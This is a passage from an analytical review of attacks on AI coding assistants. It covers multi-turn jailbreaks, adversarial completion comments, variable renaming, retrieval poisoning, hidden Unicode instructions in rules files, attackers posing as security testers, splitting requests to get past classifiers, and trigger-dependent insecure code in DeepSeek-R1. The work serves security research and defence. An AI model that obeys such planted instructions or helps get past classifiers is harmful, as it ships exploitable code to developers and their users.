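| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.7% | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 9.4% | 40.0% | 39.0% |

On this assumption, five plain requests would do about as well as the trained attacker against two of the models, and better against CodeGemma. But a model that handles a task safely once will probably do so again, so five real attempts would find fewer flaws than the formula predicts.

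Other results also suggest that RedCoder's success is not due only to having more chances. ActorAttack, a general multi-turn method, made three attempts of up to five turns per task and reached only 1.8 to 12.4 per cent. However, it was built to obtain harmful text, and its conversations may have produced less code for CodeGuru to check. A simple, inexpensive experiment is still missing, in which each model is asked for the same program five times and successes are counted in the same way.

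CodeGuru seems reasonably accurate here. A doctoral student reviewed 20 conversations by hand and agreed with it on 18. In the other two, the student found flaws that CodeGuru missed, so the published rates may be slightly too low. The student treated code as clean when its safety depended on the rest of the application.

### COMET and models built to resist

RedCoder's main targets were small open models without special protection. *COMET*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, describes a system that attacked better-defended models in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where some university teams built defended coding models and others attacked them.

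COMET produces attacks in two ways. It combines options from a grid, including the goal, the way to divide it into steps, and the style, which can be normal, role-play or social engineering (relying on false trust or authority). It also makes small changes to ordinary programming tasks, for example by reversing a piece of security advice while keeping its confident tone. Several commercial models then score each attack, favouring a medium level of disguise because defences easily detect obvious attacks, while very subtle ones may no longer produce anything harmful. A fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B predicts which attacks a defended model will refuse. Finally, COMET tries a varied sample on each opponent and concentrates on the kinds that worked.

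In the third tournament, COMET made several hundred attempts. Its success rates against four teams, based on the organisers' labels, were 17.5, 11.0, 8.5 and 15.5 per cent. These are well below RedCoder's rates, but the tasks and definitions of success differ. COMET's attempts include both requests for malware and attempts to obtain vulnerable code, so the overall rates don't show which failure was more common. The published ranking of attacks doesn't isolate the effect of role-play either.

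The highest-ranked attacks divided a goal into separate requests. Some variants had a 100 per cent success rate against particular teams, but each of those figures probably rests on a handful of attempts, because several hundred attempts were spread over more than 30 kinds of attack and several teams. Requests that looked like work on debugging tools, log processing or configuration files also did well. Attacks without a believable reason for the request often failed, as did templates that the defenders had seen many times. This fits the MalwareBench result that ordinary wording worked better than elaborate fiction.

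### Why several turns can succeed where one prompt fails

A single prompt has to state the whole goal, so a model can refuse it. In a conversation, the user can ask for parts that have legitimate uses and combine them later. Programs that list files, compress them and send data to a server are all routine, but together they can steal documents. On MOCHA, a benchmark of malicious goals divided in this way, Young and Moody report that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate was up to 54.1 percentage points lower when the attack took several turns.

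An attacker in a multi-turn conversation also learns from each reply, while one with a single prompt has to guess in advance which words will cause a refusal. In one of RedCoder's training conversations, the coding model declined a request that named a type of memory flaw. The attacker then described the same flaw in more general terms and continued.

An unsafe design in the second answer also makes unsafe code in the third more likely, much as existing insecure code did in the projects that Sun and colleagues studied. Mo and colleagues followed three conversations in which the attack succeeded. The first flaw appeared in the second answer of one conversation, the third answer of another and the fourth answer of the remaining one. In two of the conversations, later answers added different flaws.

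Role-play, personas and multi-turn pressure could all affect a steered model, though nobody has measured this. Neither SafeCoder nor SVEN trains a model to return to secure code after it has written something unsafe. In a long conversation, SVEN's prefix also shares the model's attention with more text.

### Checking one turn or the whole conversation

A guardrail can check each exchange separately or the full conversation history. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned a guardrail on 800 conversations from their own attack process and tested it both ways. The table shows RedCoder's vulnerability rate in each case.

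| Model | No guardrail | One exchange at a time | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 20.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 61.2% | 61.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.3% | 64.3% | 54.7% |

Reading the full history roughly halved the rate for CodeLlama and cut it by more than half for CodeGemma, but reduced it much less for Qwen. The guardrail was trained on similar attacks, but the attacker had also practised against a guardrail of this kind. In a separate test on 500 successful attack conversations, the custom guardrail detected 68.75 per cent, while the general-purpose Llama Guard 3 detected 15.63 per cent. Mo and colleagues do not report how often their guardrail interrupts ordinary programming conversations, which a company would need to know before using it.

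They conclude that guardrails which check single turns can't stop these attacks. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the guardrail was trained on full conversations and not on the isolated exchanges it had to judge. The experiment also counted a conversation as a successful attack only if CodeGuru flagged code in one of the answers, so running CodeGuru on each answer as it appeared and withholding any flagged code would have stopped every attack it counted. This check doesn't require the rest of the conversation, though it would have let through flaws that CodeGuru misses and caused false alarms.

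Malware requested in separate parts is a harder case, because no single answer need contain anything harmful. For example, COMET's refusal predictor, which Xu and colleagues trained on single exchanges, wrongly predicted that a defended model would accept a request to combine all the earlier pieces into a complete tool for hiding data. The defended model refused, apparently because its context included the earlier requests.

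## Attacks through comments, project code and retrieved examples

In context poisoning, the user makes an innocent request and an attacker has planted harmful text elsewhere in the model's context, whereas in most of the red-team tests the user wanted the harmful output. Researchers have tested planting the text in three places: a comment added to each completion request, the names used in a project's shared code, and the examples or documentation that an assistant looks up before it answers. None of the five studies below tested these attacks on a steered model.

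### INSEC: one comment in every request

A completion engine receives the code before and after the developer's cursor and fills the gap. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2025) describes an attack called INSEC, which adds a short comment on the line above the gap. Every request gets the same comment, whether the developer is writing a database query or a sorting function, so the attacker doesn't have to work out which requests are security-sensitive, and the engine responds about as fast as before.

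The attacker needs control over the text that the developer's editor sends. Jenko and colleagues built a plug-in for Visual Studio Code that altered the installed Copilot extension so that it added the comment to each request without showing it on screen. They did not distribute the plug-in or attack real users.

A malicious plug-in can run commands with the developer's permissions, so it could steal files directly. INSEC would suit a more patient attacker, because the flaw ends up in the finished product, looks like an ordinary Copilot mistake and remains after the plug-in is removed. An attacker could also intercept requests or resell model access through a dishonest service, without any other access to the developer's machine.

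The attacker prepares a comment for one type of weakness in advance, using only the engine's answers:

1. The search starts with a varied pool of comments. Some are random tokens, some favour the insecure way of writing the code, and some falsely suggest that an earlier line has already cleaned the input.
2. The engine completes four training tasks 16 times with each comment, and a simple set of rules counts the vulnerable completions.
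3. The search keeps the 20 best comments, replaces random tokens in each to make new ones, and scores those too.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, four further tasks decide which comment wins.

Scoring 20 new comments takes 1,280 short completions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an OpenAI model, the whole search cost at most $5.80 per weakness.

The final test used four new tasks for each of 16 CWEs, in five languages, with 100 completions per task. CodeQL flagged the vulnerable completions, with 98 per cent precision in a manual check of 50 samples. Under attack, the share of vulnerable completions rose from 22 to 73 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and reached 80 per cent for StarCoder-3B and 82 per cent for CodeLlama-7B. The rise was around 50 percentage points across all the engines, including Copilot as of June 2024.

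To see whether developers would notice a loss of quality, Jenko and colleagues removed single lines from working HumanEval programs and asked the engines to restore them. The attack lowered the weaker engines' scores by up to 22 per cent, but barely affected those of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot. Larger StarCoder2 models also lost less than smaller ones. More capable models seem better at ignoring the comment where it is irrelevant, which makes the attack harder to notice.

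However, CodeQL checked a different set of programs for vulnerabilities, so a vulnerable completion that crashes would still count as a success for INSEC. The 73 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often the attack produces working, exploitable code, although a completion that fills a small gap in existing code has fewer ways to fail than a whole program.

### Plain instructions and meaningless tokens

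Some INSEC comments simply override instructions. In one Go task, an unoptimised comment favouring a 1,024-bit encryption key made CodeLlama-7B use that weak key size every time. SafeCoder's training example teaches a model to avoid the same flaw.

Other comments are more effective because they contain tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. In a Python task about sending files to a web browser, a comment naming the unsafe function made 65 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's completions vulnerable. The search kept that name and replaced the other words with unusual characters, which raised the rate to 96 per cent. In a C task about reserving memory for a piece of text, none of the starting comments made more than 14 per cent of StarCoder-3B's completions vulnerable. A comment that began as random tokens eventually reached 63 per cent, although it was not the most effective comment at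 the start.

The second group is more like the stray letters in Sternfeld and colleagues' experiments than like cue inversion. Unlike those letters, an INSEC comment has to work on tasks the attacker has never seen. Five tokens were enough for most engines and weaknesses.

The attack's effect varied widely between weaknesses, which the averages don't show. With CodeLlama-7B, more than a third of the CWEs had vulnerability rates above 90 per cent under attack, up from near zero in several cases. The rate didn't rise for two others, because the model already wrote those flaws so often. The loss of function also varied, with comments for some weaknesses reducing the HumanEval score by at least a quarter and others barely reducing it.

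An attacker can also optimise the comment on a different model from the one they target. Comments optimised on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate to 55 and 59 per cent. These increases are about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain from attacking it directly. A provider might notice the thousands of near-identical requests in a direct attack, but it can't see a search that runs on the attacker's own hardware.

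An attacker can also combine comments that target different weaknesses. With four comments, the vulnerability rate and the functional score both stayed high. With all 16, the vulnerability rate was still almost twice that of the unattacked engine, but the longer insertion lowered the functional score more.

### XOXO: new names for old code

In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can contribute code to the victim's project but can't access the victim's editor. The attacker only renames variables, parameters, functions or class members, replacing each name everywhere so that the program behaves exactly as before. When the victim later asks an assistant for a new function, the assistant includes the renamed code in its prompt, and the new names change what the model writes.

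Someone with the right to change a project could also insert a vulnerability directly, but a reviewer may spot it. A rename contains no flaw for a reviewer to find, and the project's history would attribute the resulting vulnerability to the colleague who accepted the assistant's suggestion.

The attack depends on assistants collecting code without asking. Štorek and colleagues examined seven assistants, including Copilot, Cursor and Tabnine, by inspecting the traffic between each assistant and its model. All seven gathered context automatically, and none let the developer view, limit or log what it gathered. The m​odel received the snippets as one unlabelled text, the problem Munir and colleagues describe.

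Štorek and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Copilot in a small web application built with Django, a Python framework. The attacker removed one word from the name of a shared setting. Both the old and the new name referred to raw database queries. With the old name in the file, Copilot wrote a search page that used Django's own protection against SQL injection, but with the new name it placed the visitor's text inside an SQL command. The result was the same over several sessions and after the setting was moved to another file. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub, and this attack had stopped working by the time they submitted their paper. This is one hand-made case, so it does not show how often such a rename would succeed.

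To measure the attack's success rate, they used the 25 or so Python tasks in CWEval. Each prompt contained the task, three randomly chosen solved problems, and an instruction to follow their style and naming. The attacker could change names only in the solved problems. An attack succeeded if the model wrote working, secure code before the change and working, vulnerable code after it. The audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec did not report this comparison.

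The attack's success rate averaged 52.26 per cent across eight models, and the resulting programs contained 17 types of weakness. The rate was 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and 50 per cent against GPT-4.1. Among the open models, a search that tried one rename at a time succeeded against 23 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's secure programs and 67 per cent of DeepSeek Coder 33B's. The study's abstract gives an average of 73.20 per cent, which also includes two benchmarks on which the attack only had to cause ordinary bugs.

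The published attack success rates are based on few programs. Without an attack, the models wrote working, secure code for 36 to 52 per cent of the tasks. These percentages move in steps of four points, which suggests that there were 25 tasks. If so, the attack made 6 of GPT-4.1's roughly 12 secure programs vulnerable, and about 4 of Claude's 10. That is about 24 per cent of all tasks for GPT-4.1 and 16 per cent for Claude. One program more or less would change the published success rates by eight to ten points.

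The average attack on CWEval also needed between about 2,900 and 5,900 queries, depending on the model, and the attacker had to repeat the search for every task. One harmful rename among thousands counts as a success, so the success rates don't mean that half of all renames are dangerous. An attacker would have to predict which function the colleague will request and reproduce the assistant's context closely enough for the same rename to work. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a rename may not transfer to a different context.

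When they sampled randomly at a temperature of 1.0, the success rate against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose to 82.5 per cent. They conclude that higher temperatures make models easier to attack, but some of the rise may come from repeated sampling alone. A model that samples randomly will sometimes write the vulnerable version from the original prompt too, and the search gave the model an average of 1,456 chances to write it. Sending the unchanged prompt equally often would show how much of the rise comes from the new names.

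### Falling confidence and missing checks

Trying renames at random wastes queries, so Štorek and colleagues also built a search guided by the model's confidence. They define confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer:

confidence = (1/n) · Σ log P(yₜ | context, earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. A value of −0.1 means the model gave its chosen tokens a typical probability of about 0.90, and −0.2 means about 0.82.

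The search first tries single renames and records how far each one lowers this value. If none produces a flaw, it combines them, starting with those that lowered confidence the most. This relies on the observation that two renames that each reduce confidence usually reduce it further together. The statistical evidence for this pattern was strong on average, but the pattern doesn't hold for every pair.

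Lower confidence could lead to a flaw because small changes can reverse close choices at temperature zero, as with Sternfeld and colleagues' stray letters. If the first token of an input check has a probability of 0.95, a small change leaves it in first place, but if earlier renames have reduced that probability to 0.55, one more may put another token ahead and remove the check. However, the score covers every token in the answer, and most have nothing to do with security. The search therefore targets general uncertainty and relies on the security tests to detect any resulting vulnerability.

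This may explain why the guidance helped so little on CWEval, where it raised the success rate by two to seven points for four of the open models and lowered it by almost three for DeepSeek Coder 33B. Success rates often varied by as much between runs with different random seeds. Confidence was more useful for causing ordinary bugs, where it improved the success rate by up to nine points. Unguided single renames accounted for most of the success in causing vulnerabilities.

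The published examples suggest that the attacks make models leave out code that handles unsafe input. In one, GPT-4.1 was asked for a function that stores a value in a web response's header. Its original code rejected values with line breaks, which an attacker can use to add their own headers. When an unrelated function in the context was renamed, GPT-4.1 left out that check. In another example, Claude's code no longer neutralised special characters in a username before displaying it on a web page, so a visitor could use their name to run code in other people's browsers.

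In a third case, the check remained but became weaker. GPT-4.1's original function allowed redirects to a named website and its subdomains. The later version tested only whether the address ended with that website's domain name, so an unrelated domain with the same ending would also pass.

These are failures of omission, like the missing folder check that Sternfeld and colleagues caused with one stray letter. Nothing in the program looks strange, so a reviewer has to notice that a line is missing. The renamed code may be easier to notice. Štorek and colleagues call their changes natural because, for most models, the old and new versions scored above 98 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, an automatic measure of similarity between programs. But CodeBLEU doesn't measure whether a name makes sense. In the header example, a function that greets users received a name unrelated to greetings, and a human reviewer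 might well question it.

### Vulnerable examples in the library

In retrieval-augmented code generation, an assistant searches a collection of code, called a knowledge base, and adds the closest matches to the prompt. If developers fill the knowledge base from public repositories, an attacker may be able to poison it by publishing code, without access to the victim's editor or project.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, used 12,053 real functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The clean knowledge base held all the repaired versions. For each request, the attacker added the best-matching vulnerable functions. The assistant then retrieved one example, and the model wrote its answer.

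They compared JINA, a retriever that converts text into vectors that reflect its meaning, with BM25, which looks for shared words. The attacker used a third retriever to choose the poisoned examples, since a real attacker wouldn't know which retriever the victim uses. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged vulnerable after the attacker added zero, one or nine poisoned examples. The last row gives the percentage of prompts that contained a poisoned example.

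| Model | JINA: 0 | 1 | 9 | BM25: 0 | 1 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 42 | 47 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 34 | 37 | 22 | 28 | 33 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29 | 48 | 53 | 27 | 33 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25 | 44 | 50 | 28 | 33 | 35 |
| Poison in the prompt | 0 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

According to the study's abstract, a single poisoned example can "compromise up to 48%" of the generated code. That figure is CodeLlama's total vulnerability rate with JINA. The rate was already 29 per cent without poisoning, so the attack added 19 percentage points.

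The effect on a prompt that actually contained the poison was much larger, because only 38 per cent of them did. If CodeLlama kept its ordinary rate of 29 per cent on the rest, its rate on the poisoned prompts was

(0.48 − 0.62 × 0.29) / 0.38 = 0.79

CodeLlama therefore copied the flaw or wrote another one in roughly four out of five such cases. Most of the protection came from the retriever returning a different example.

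With BM25 retrieval and nine poisoned examples, Llama-3's vulnerability rate rose by 11 points, although only 7 per cent of the prompts contained a poisoned example. Each prompt held one example, so the attack could have caused at most 7 points of the rise. At least four points must have another source, such as variation in the model's answers or in the judge's verdicts. Small differences in this table are therefore unreliable, but the rises of 16 to 19 points with JINA are too large to dismiss in this way.

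The judge, DeepSeek-V2.5, agreed with human reviewers on 72 to 84 per cent of a sample, depending on the programming language. Random mistakes would usually shrink the difference between the clean and poisoned conditions. They would also distort the starting rates, so the judge's errors may account for part of the 29 per cent of answers marked vulnerable with a clean knowledge base.

The set-up made the retrieved code unusually influential. JINA ranked the repaired version of the requested function first for 79 per cent of the requests, so the model often had a near-complete answer. The vulnerable version matches the request equally well, and a real knowledge base will seldom contain either. When Lin and colleagues grouped requests by how closely the retrieved code matched them, the average vulnerability rate rose from 28 per cent for the worst matches to 53 per cent for the best.

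The attack also depended on knowing what a developer would ask for, which helped far more than adding many vulnerable functions. To test an attacker without this knowledge, Lin and colleagues spread vulnerable functions across common kinds of code. Adding about 2,400 of them, equivalent to 20 per cent of the knowledge base, raised CodeLlama's rate with JINA only from 29 to 36 per cent.

### CodePoisonRAG: a flaw made to order

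Lin and colleagues took their poisoned code from existing vulnerabilities, so the attacker had to accept whatever flaw a matching function contained. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, instead start with a secure function for a task they expect someone to request, and add a flaw of their choice. In one example, a Java function for downloading log files checks that the requested file is inside the log folder. The attacker replaces this check with a command that only removes spaces from the file name. The rest of the function stays the same, and a false comment describes it as safe.

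Gadey and colleagues made 85 such functions, covering ten CWEs in Java and C, and added them to the 12,053 secure ones. Each had one matching request. The retriever placed every poisoned function among the three examples in the prompt, and did so again after the researchers reworded all the requests. The generated code contained the chosen flaw in 79 of 85 cases (93 per cent) with Code Llama 13B, and in 68 (80 per cent) with each of Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B.

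The model mostly copied the code it saw, so the flaw in that code mattered far more than the false, reassuring comments about it. Without those comments, the attack still succeeded in 77 cases with Code Llama, only two fewer than with them.

With secure examples instead of poisoned ones, Code Llama produced the same flaws in 25 of the 85 cases, so the attack added 54 cases, or about 64 percentage points. That is more than three times the rise in Lin and colleagues' test of Code Llama, partly because the poisoned examples reached every prompt here but only 38 per cent of the prompts in their test.

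Gadey and colleagues compare their attack with the earlier one on four types of flaw and report average success rates of 97 per cent and 67 per cent respectively, but the two figures measure different things. For the 67 per cent figure, Lin and colleagues considered only answers for which the retriever had returned vulnerable code, with five poisoned functions available per request, and counted any vulnerability as a success. Gadey and colleagues required a particular flaw, and they used their own requests and a different judge. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from tailoring the flaw.

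The results also depend on the choice of judge within the study. GLM-5.1 found the chosen flaw in 80 per cent of Qwen's answers, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found it in 100 per cent of the same answers. Gadey and colleagues sensibly used GLM-5.1, the stricter of the two, as their main judge. Neither judge ran the code, so the study doesn't establish how many of the vulnerable functions work.

For 50 programming tasks that the attacker had not planned for, a poisoned function entered the prompt eight times, and six of the resulting answers contained the flaw. This agrees with the earlier results, which also showed that poisoned code seldom reaches an unexpected request but that a model usually copies it when it is in the prompt.

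### ImportSnare: ordinary code, hostile package

Retrieved documentation can also direct a developer to malicious software without adding a flaw to the generated code. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted text that recommends an attacker-controlled package with a name similar to that of a popular one. The developer's program fails to import the package because it is missing, so the developer installs it, and the attacker's code then runs on the developer's machine.

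The attacker adds two parts to the poisoned document. One part has small character changes that move the document up the retriever's ranking, and the other is an innocuous-looking code comment that encourages the model to choose the attacker's package. Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker can add documents but not change existing ones, and knows what developers typically ask but not their exact requests. The attacker may wait to see which package names the assistant recommends before uploading packages under those names.

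Models tend strongly to recommend particular packages. When Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a machine-learning library 100 times, it named the same one every time. The attack has to overcome this tendency, and it succeeded more than half the time for popular libraries such as matplotlib, which draws charts. It could also work when poisoned documents made up only 0.01 per cent of the collection, though not necessarily more than half the time.

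These rates measure only how often the model recommends the malicious package. For harm to follow, the developer must not know the real package's name and must install and run the malicious one without checking it. CodeQL or Bandit might find nothing wrong with the generated program, because it only imports the package that contains the malicious code.

### Five meanings of success

The percentages from these studies can't form a ranking, because each attack has its own goal and denominator.

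| Study and model | What counts as success | Out of | Before | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenko and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | The chosen flaw, according to CodeQL | All completions of new tasks | 22% | 73% |
| Štorek and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Working code that fails a security test | Programs that worked and were secure | 0%, by definition | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues, CodeLlama with JINA | Any flaw, according to an AI judge | All requests | 29% | 48% |
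| Gadey and colleagues, Code Llama | The poison retrieved and the chosen flaw present | 85 requests the attacker expected | 29% for the flaw alone | 93% |
| Ye and colleagues, several models | A recommendation of the attacker's package | Coding requests | Presumably near 0% | Over 50% for some libraries |

INSEC and XOXO differ most in whether a single attack is reused across tasks. An INSEC comment is fixed before the test and has to work on unfamiliar tasks, so its 73 per cent estimates how often the attack would work against a developer who installed the plug-in. XOXO searches for a new rename on each task and measures success on that same task, so its 50 per cent estimates how often a patient attacker who knows the task could find a rename that works.

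However, XOXO provides the strongest evidence about exploitable code, because it is the only one of the five attacks whose vulnerability rate comes from programs that also passed functional tests. Lin and colleagues measured how closely the generated code resembled the correct version. That similarity hardly changed under attack, but a function can closely resemble the correct version and still fail.

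The attacks also require different kinds of access. An INSEC attacker needs control of the developer's requests, and an XOXO attacker needs a contributor's rights. A retrieval attacker only has to publish the poisoned text, but then has to wait for someone to add it to a knowledge base. All the retrieval studies start with the poisoned text already in the knowledge base, so their rates don't account for the chance that it is never added.

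### What the attacks imply for steered models

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev worked on both INSEC and SVEN, but the INSEC tests include neither SVEN nor SafeCoder. Of the five studies, CodePoisonRAG came closest to testing a steered system. It tested CodeGuarder, which adds security advice to the prompt but does not change the model or its decoding. The attack still succeeded in 40 to 71 per cent of cases.

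A rough estimate for INSEC is possible with the log-odds used earlier for the audit. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the share of secure completions fell from 78 to 27 per cent:

- ordinary requests: ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 1.27
- with the INSEC comment: ln(0.27 / 0.73) = −0.99
- change: −2.26

The optimised comment had a considerably stronger effect than cue inversion, which lowered the log-odds of secure code from SVEN's CodeGen-2B by 1.28. If the comment had the same effect on SVEN, SVEN's security rate would fall from 93.7 to about 61 per cent. A comment prepared on another model, with the weaker effect measured in the transfer test, would lower the rate to about 74 to 77 per cent.

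These figures are valid only if the steering and the comment act independently, and they combine results from different models and tasks. The audit's results suggest that hostile comments may weaken the prefix, which would make the estimate too optimistic. An attacker with access to the steered model could also repeat the search on it and find a comment that exploits its weaknesses. But steering may be most effective against the flaws that some comments request, such as short encryption keys in SafeCoder's case.

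Steering may or may not protect against XOXO. Steering that makes an input check much more probable should leave fewer cases in which a new name makes the model omit it. But the attacker gets thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed per task. SVEN and SafeCoder train on functions with many different names, which may help, though neither method trains a model to give the same answer when only the names change.

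The most relevant result for retrieved examples is SVEN's perfect score when an unsafe database function appeared above the request, though that test covered only SQL injection. An unsafe retrieved function that solves the requested task almost exactly may be much harder to defend against than a nearby function that only sets a bad example.

There is little reason to expect SVEN or SafeCoder to protect against ImportSnare, because neither teaches a model which packages to trust. A steered model could write a safe customer lookup and still import the attacker's database library.

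## What has been seen in deployed coding assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the requests and counted both failures and successes. Reports about products in use rarely include such counts. Security companies publish the attacks that worked and developers publish the misuse they caught, so these reports show that something can happen but not how often it does. The report of the renamed setting that changed Copilot's database code is one example. However, such reports can show how an assistant behaves with its real instructions, filters and context. None of them concerns a model known to have had security steering.

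### Hidden instructions in rules files

Many coding assistants first read a rules file, a text file in the project that sets out a team's coding standards and preferred methods. Teams share these files internally, and developers download them from public collections. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) showed how an attacker could use one.

Researchers at Pillar Security hid instructions in a rules file that appeared to contain only advice on HTML. The instructions were in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but readable by a language model. When the researchers asked the assistant Cursor for a simple HTML page, it produced one that loaded a script from an attacker-controlled website, and its reply did not mention the script. The same attack worked on GitHub Copilot. The reference list in Pillar's article includes a harmless example of the technique,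 a link title containing an invisible request for AI systems to add emoji and a joke about being hacked.

According to SC Media, the hidden text in the rules file described the script as company policy and as necessary for the project's security. This presents the unsafe step as a protective one, which cue inversion does not do. The training of SVEN and SafeCoder includes no such case.

Rules files are also hard to classify under the distinction Munir and colleagues draw between the developer's own text and text from outside. A downloaded file comes from outside, but once a developer adds it to the project, it has the same authority as the developer's own instructions. An assistant that followed only the developer's instructions would therefore still follow it. The file then affects every later session by every member of the team, and often remains in copies of the project.

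Karliner lists weak encryption, flawed login checks and disabled input validation as possible effects, but the demonstration only added a script. A reviewer can see the script in the finished page, unlike a missing input check. Karliner also doesn't say how many attempts were made, so the success rate is unknown.

Pillar told Cursor about the attack on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that users were responsible for the risk, and kept that position after receiving a fuller demonstration. Pillar told GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. That answer is reasonable for the generated page, which a developer can read, but not for a rules file whose harmful part is invisible.

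On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning makes the text much easier to notice for anyone who views the file there, but it does not stop an assistant from following it. It also does not flag harmful rules written in visible text, such as one that recommends an outdated encryption method for compatibility.

### Attackers who posed as security testers

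The best-known case of role-play in a real attack involved malicious users rather than planted text. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

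The attackers said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the work as defensive testing. Anthropic called role-play "the key", as quoted in The Blaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack*. This persona was far less elaborate than the nested stories in MalwareBench. Real testers break into their clients' systems with permission and make many of the same requests. The case therefore fits the benchmark's finding that ordinary wording often works better than fiction.

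It is unclear how much the tester persona contributed. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same group made the same requests without the story, or a count of other attackers who tried the story and were refused. Anthropic can also see only what happens on its own service. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group codes under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, but the list does not show how many of those groups posed as testers.

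Later tests suggest that the weakness persists. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is somewhat more likely than the earlier Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. Opus 5 was vulnerable to requests framed as fiction or role-play, according to a summary of its card by the security company NeuralTrust.

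Anthropic's response relies less on the model's judgement of who the user is. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has extra classifiers, which are separate programs that block certain kinds of request. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Fable blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. Organisations that need this help can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. A false job title in the prompt should therefore be less effective than it was in 2025, but honest testers who have not applied will also be turned away.

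Splitting up the work can still get around the classifiers. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known exploits. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers instead asked for pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of the ten produced a working exploit, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the steps that turned the material into an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's contribution, but it reports no test of this.

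### Words that changed DeepSeek-R1's code

A prompt can also make code less secure without anyone intending it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports this effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly instead of using DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters could not have influenced the results.

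The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's request. The plain version told the model that it was an assistant that generates code. Other versions added a client, a place or a group, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. None of these additions had any bearing on the task. With 121 versions of the system prompt and five answers to each combination, the total was

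121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 answers per model

A language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the rise of 8.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 43 per cent. The log-odds of secure code fell by 0.47, a little over a third of the effect of cue inversion on SVEN's CodeGen-2B.

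The 27.2 per cent figure is not very reliable. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so the figure represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. This also seems to be the largest increase among 120 altered versions, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

The results for each trigger across all its versions are better evidence. CrowdStrike's list contains 13 named organisations, 11 general descriptions of a client and eight places or groups. The total of 121 fits a design in which the named organisations appeared alone and everything else appeared in every combination, including "none":

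(11 + 1) × (8 + 1) + 13 = 121

If so, "based in Tibet" appeared with 12 different clients across 3,000 answers. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in north-western China) and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China). It does not give the rate for each or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

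The AI judge agreed with a human reviewer about which code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of 85 randomly chosen answers. But sensitive words in the generated code, such as in the title of a web page, could influence the judge, as with the altered comments in the audit by Tessa and colleagues.

DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, often after planning a full answer in its visible reasoning. These refusals make the vulnerability rate for Falun Gong harder to interpret. If the rate excludes them, it is based on little more than half the requests, but if it counts them as answers without a flaw, it understates how often the finished programs were vulnerable.

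CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to satisfy Chinese rules on political content may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association spread to the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. The explanation gets some support from a smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which often showed an even stronger bias, suggesting that the bias was passed on through those answers.

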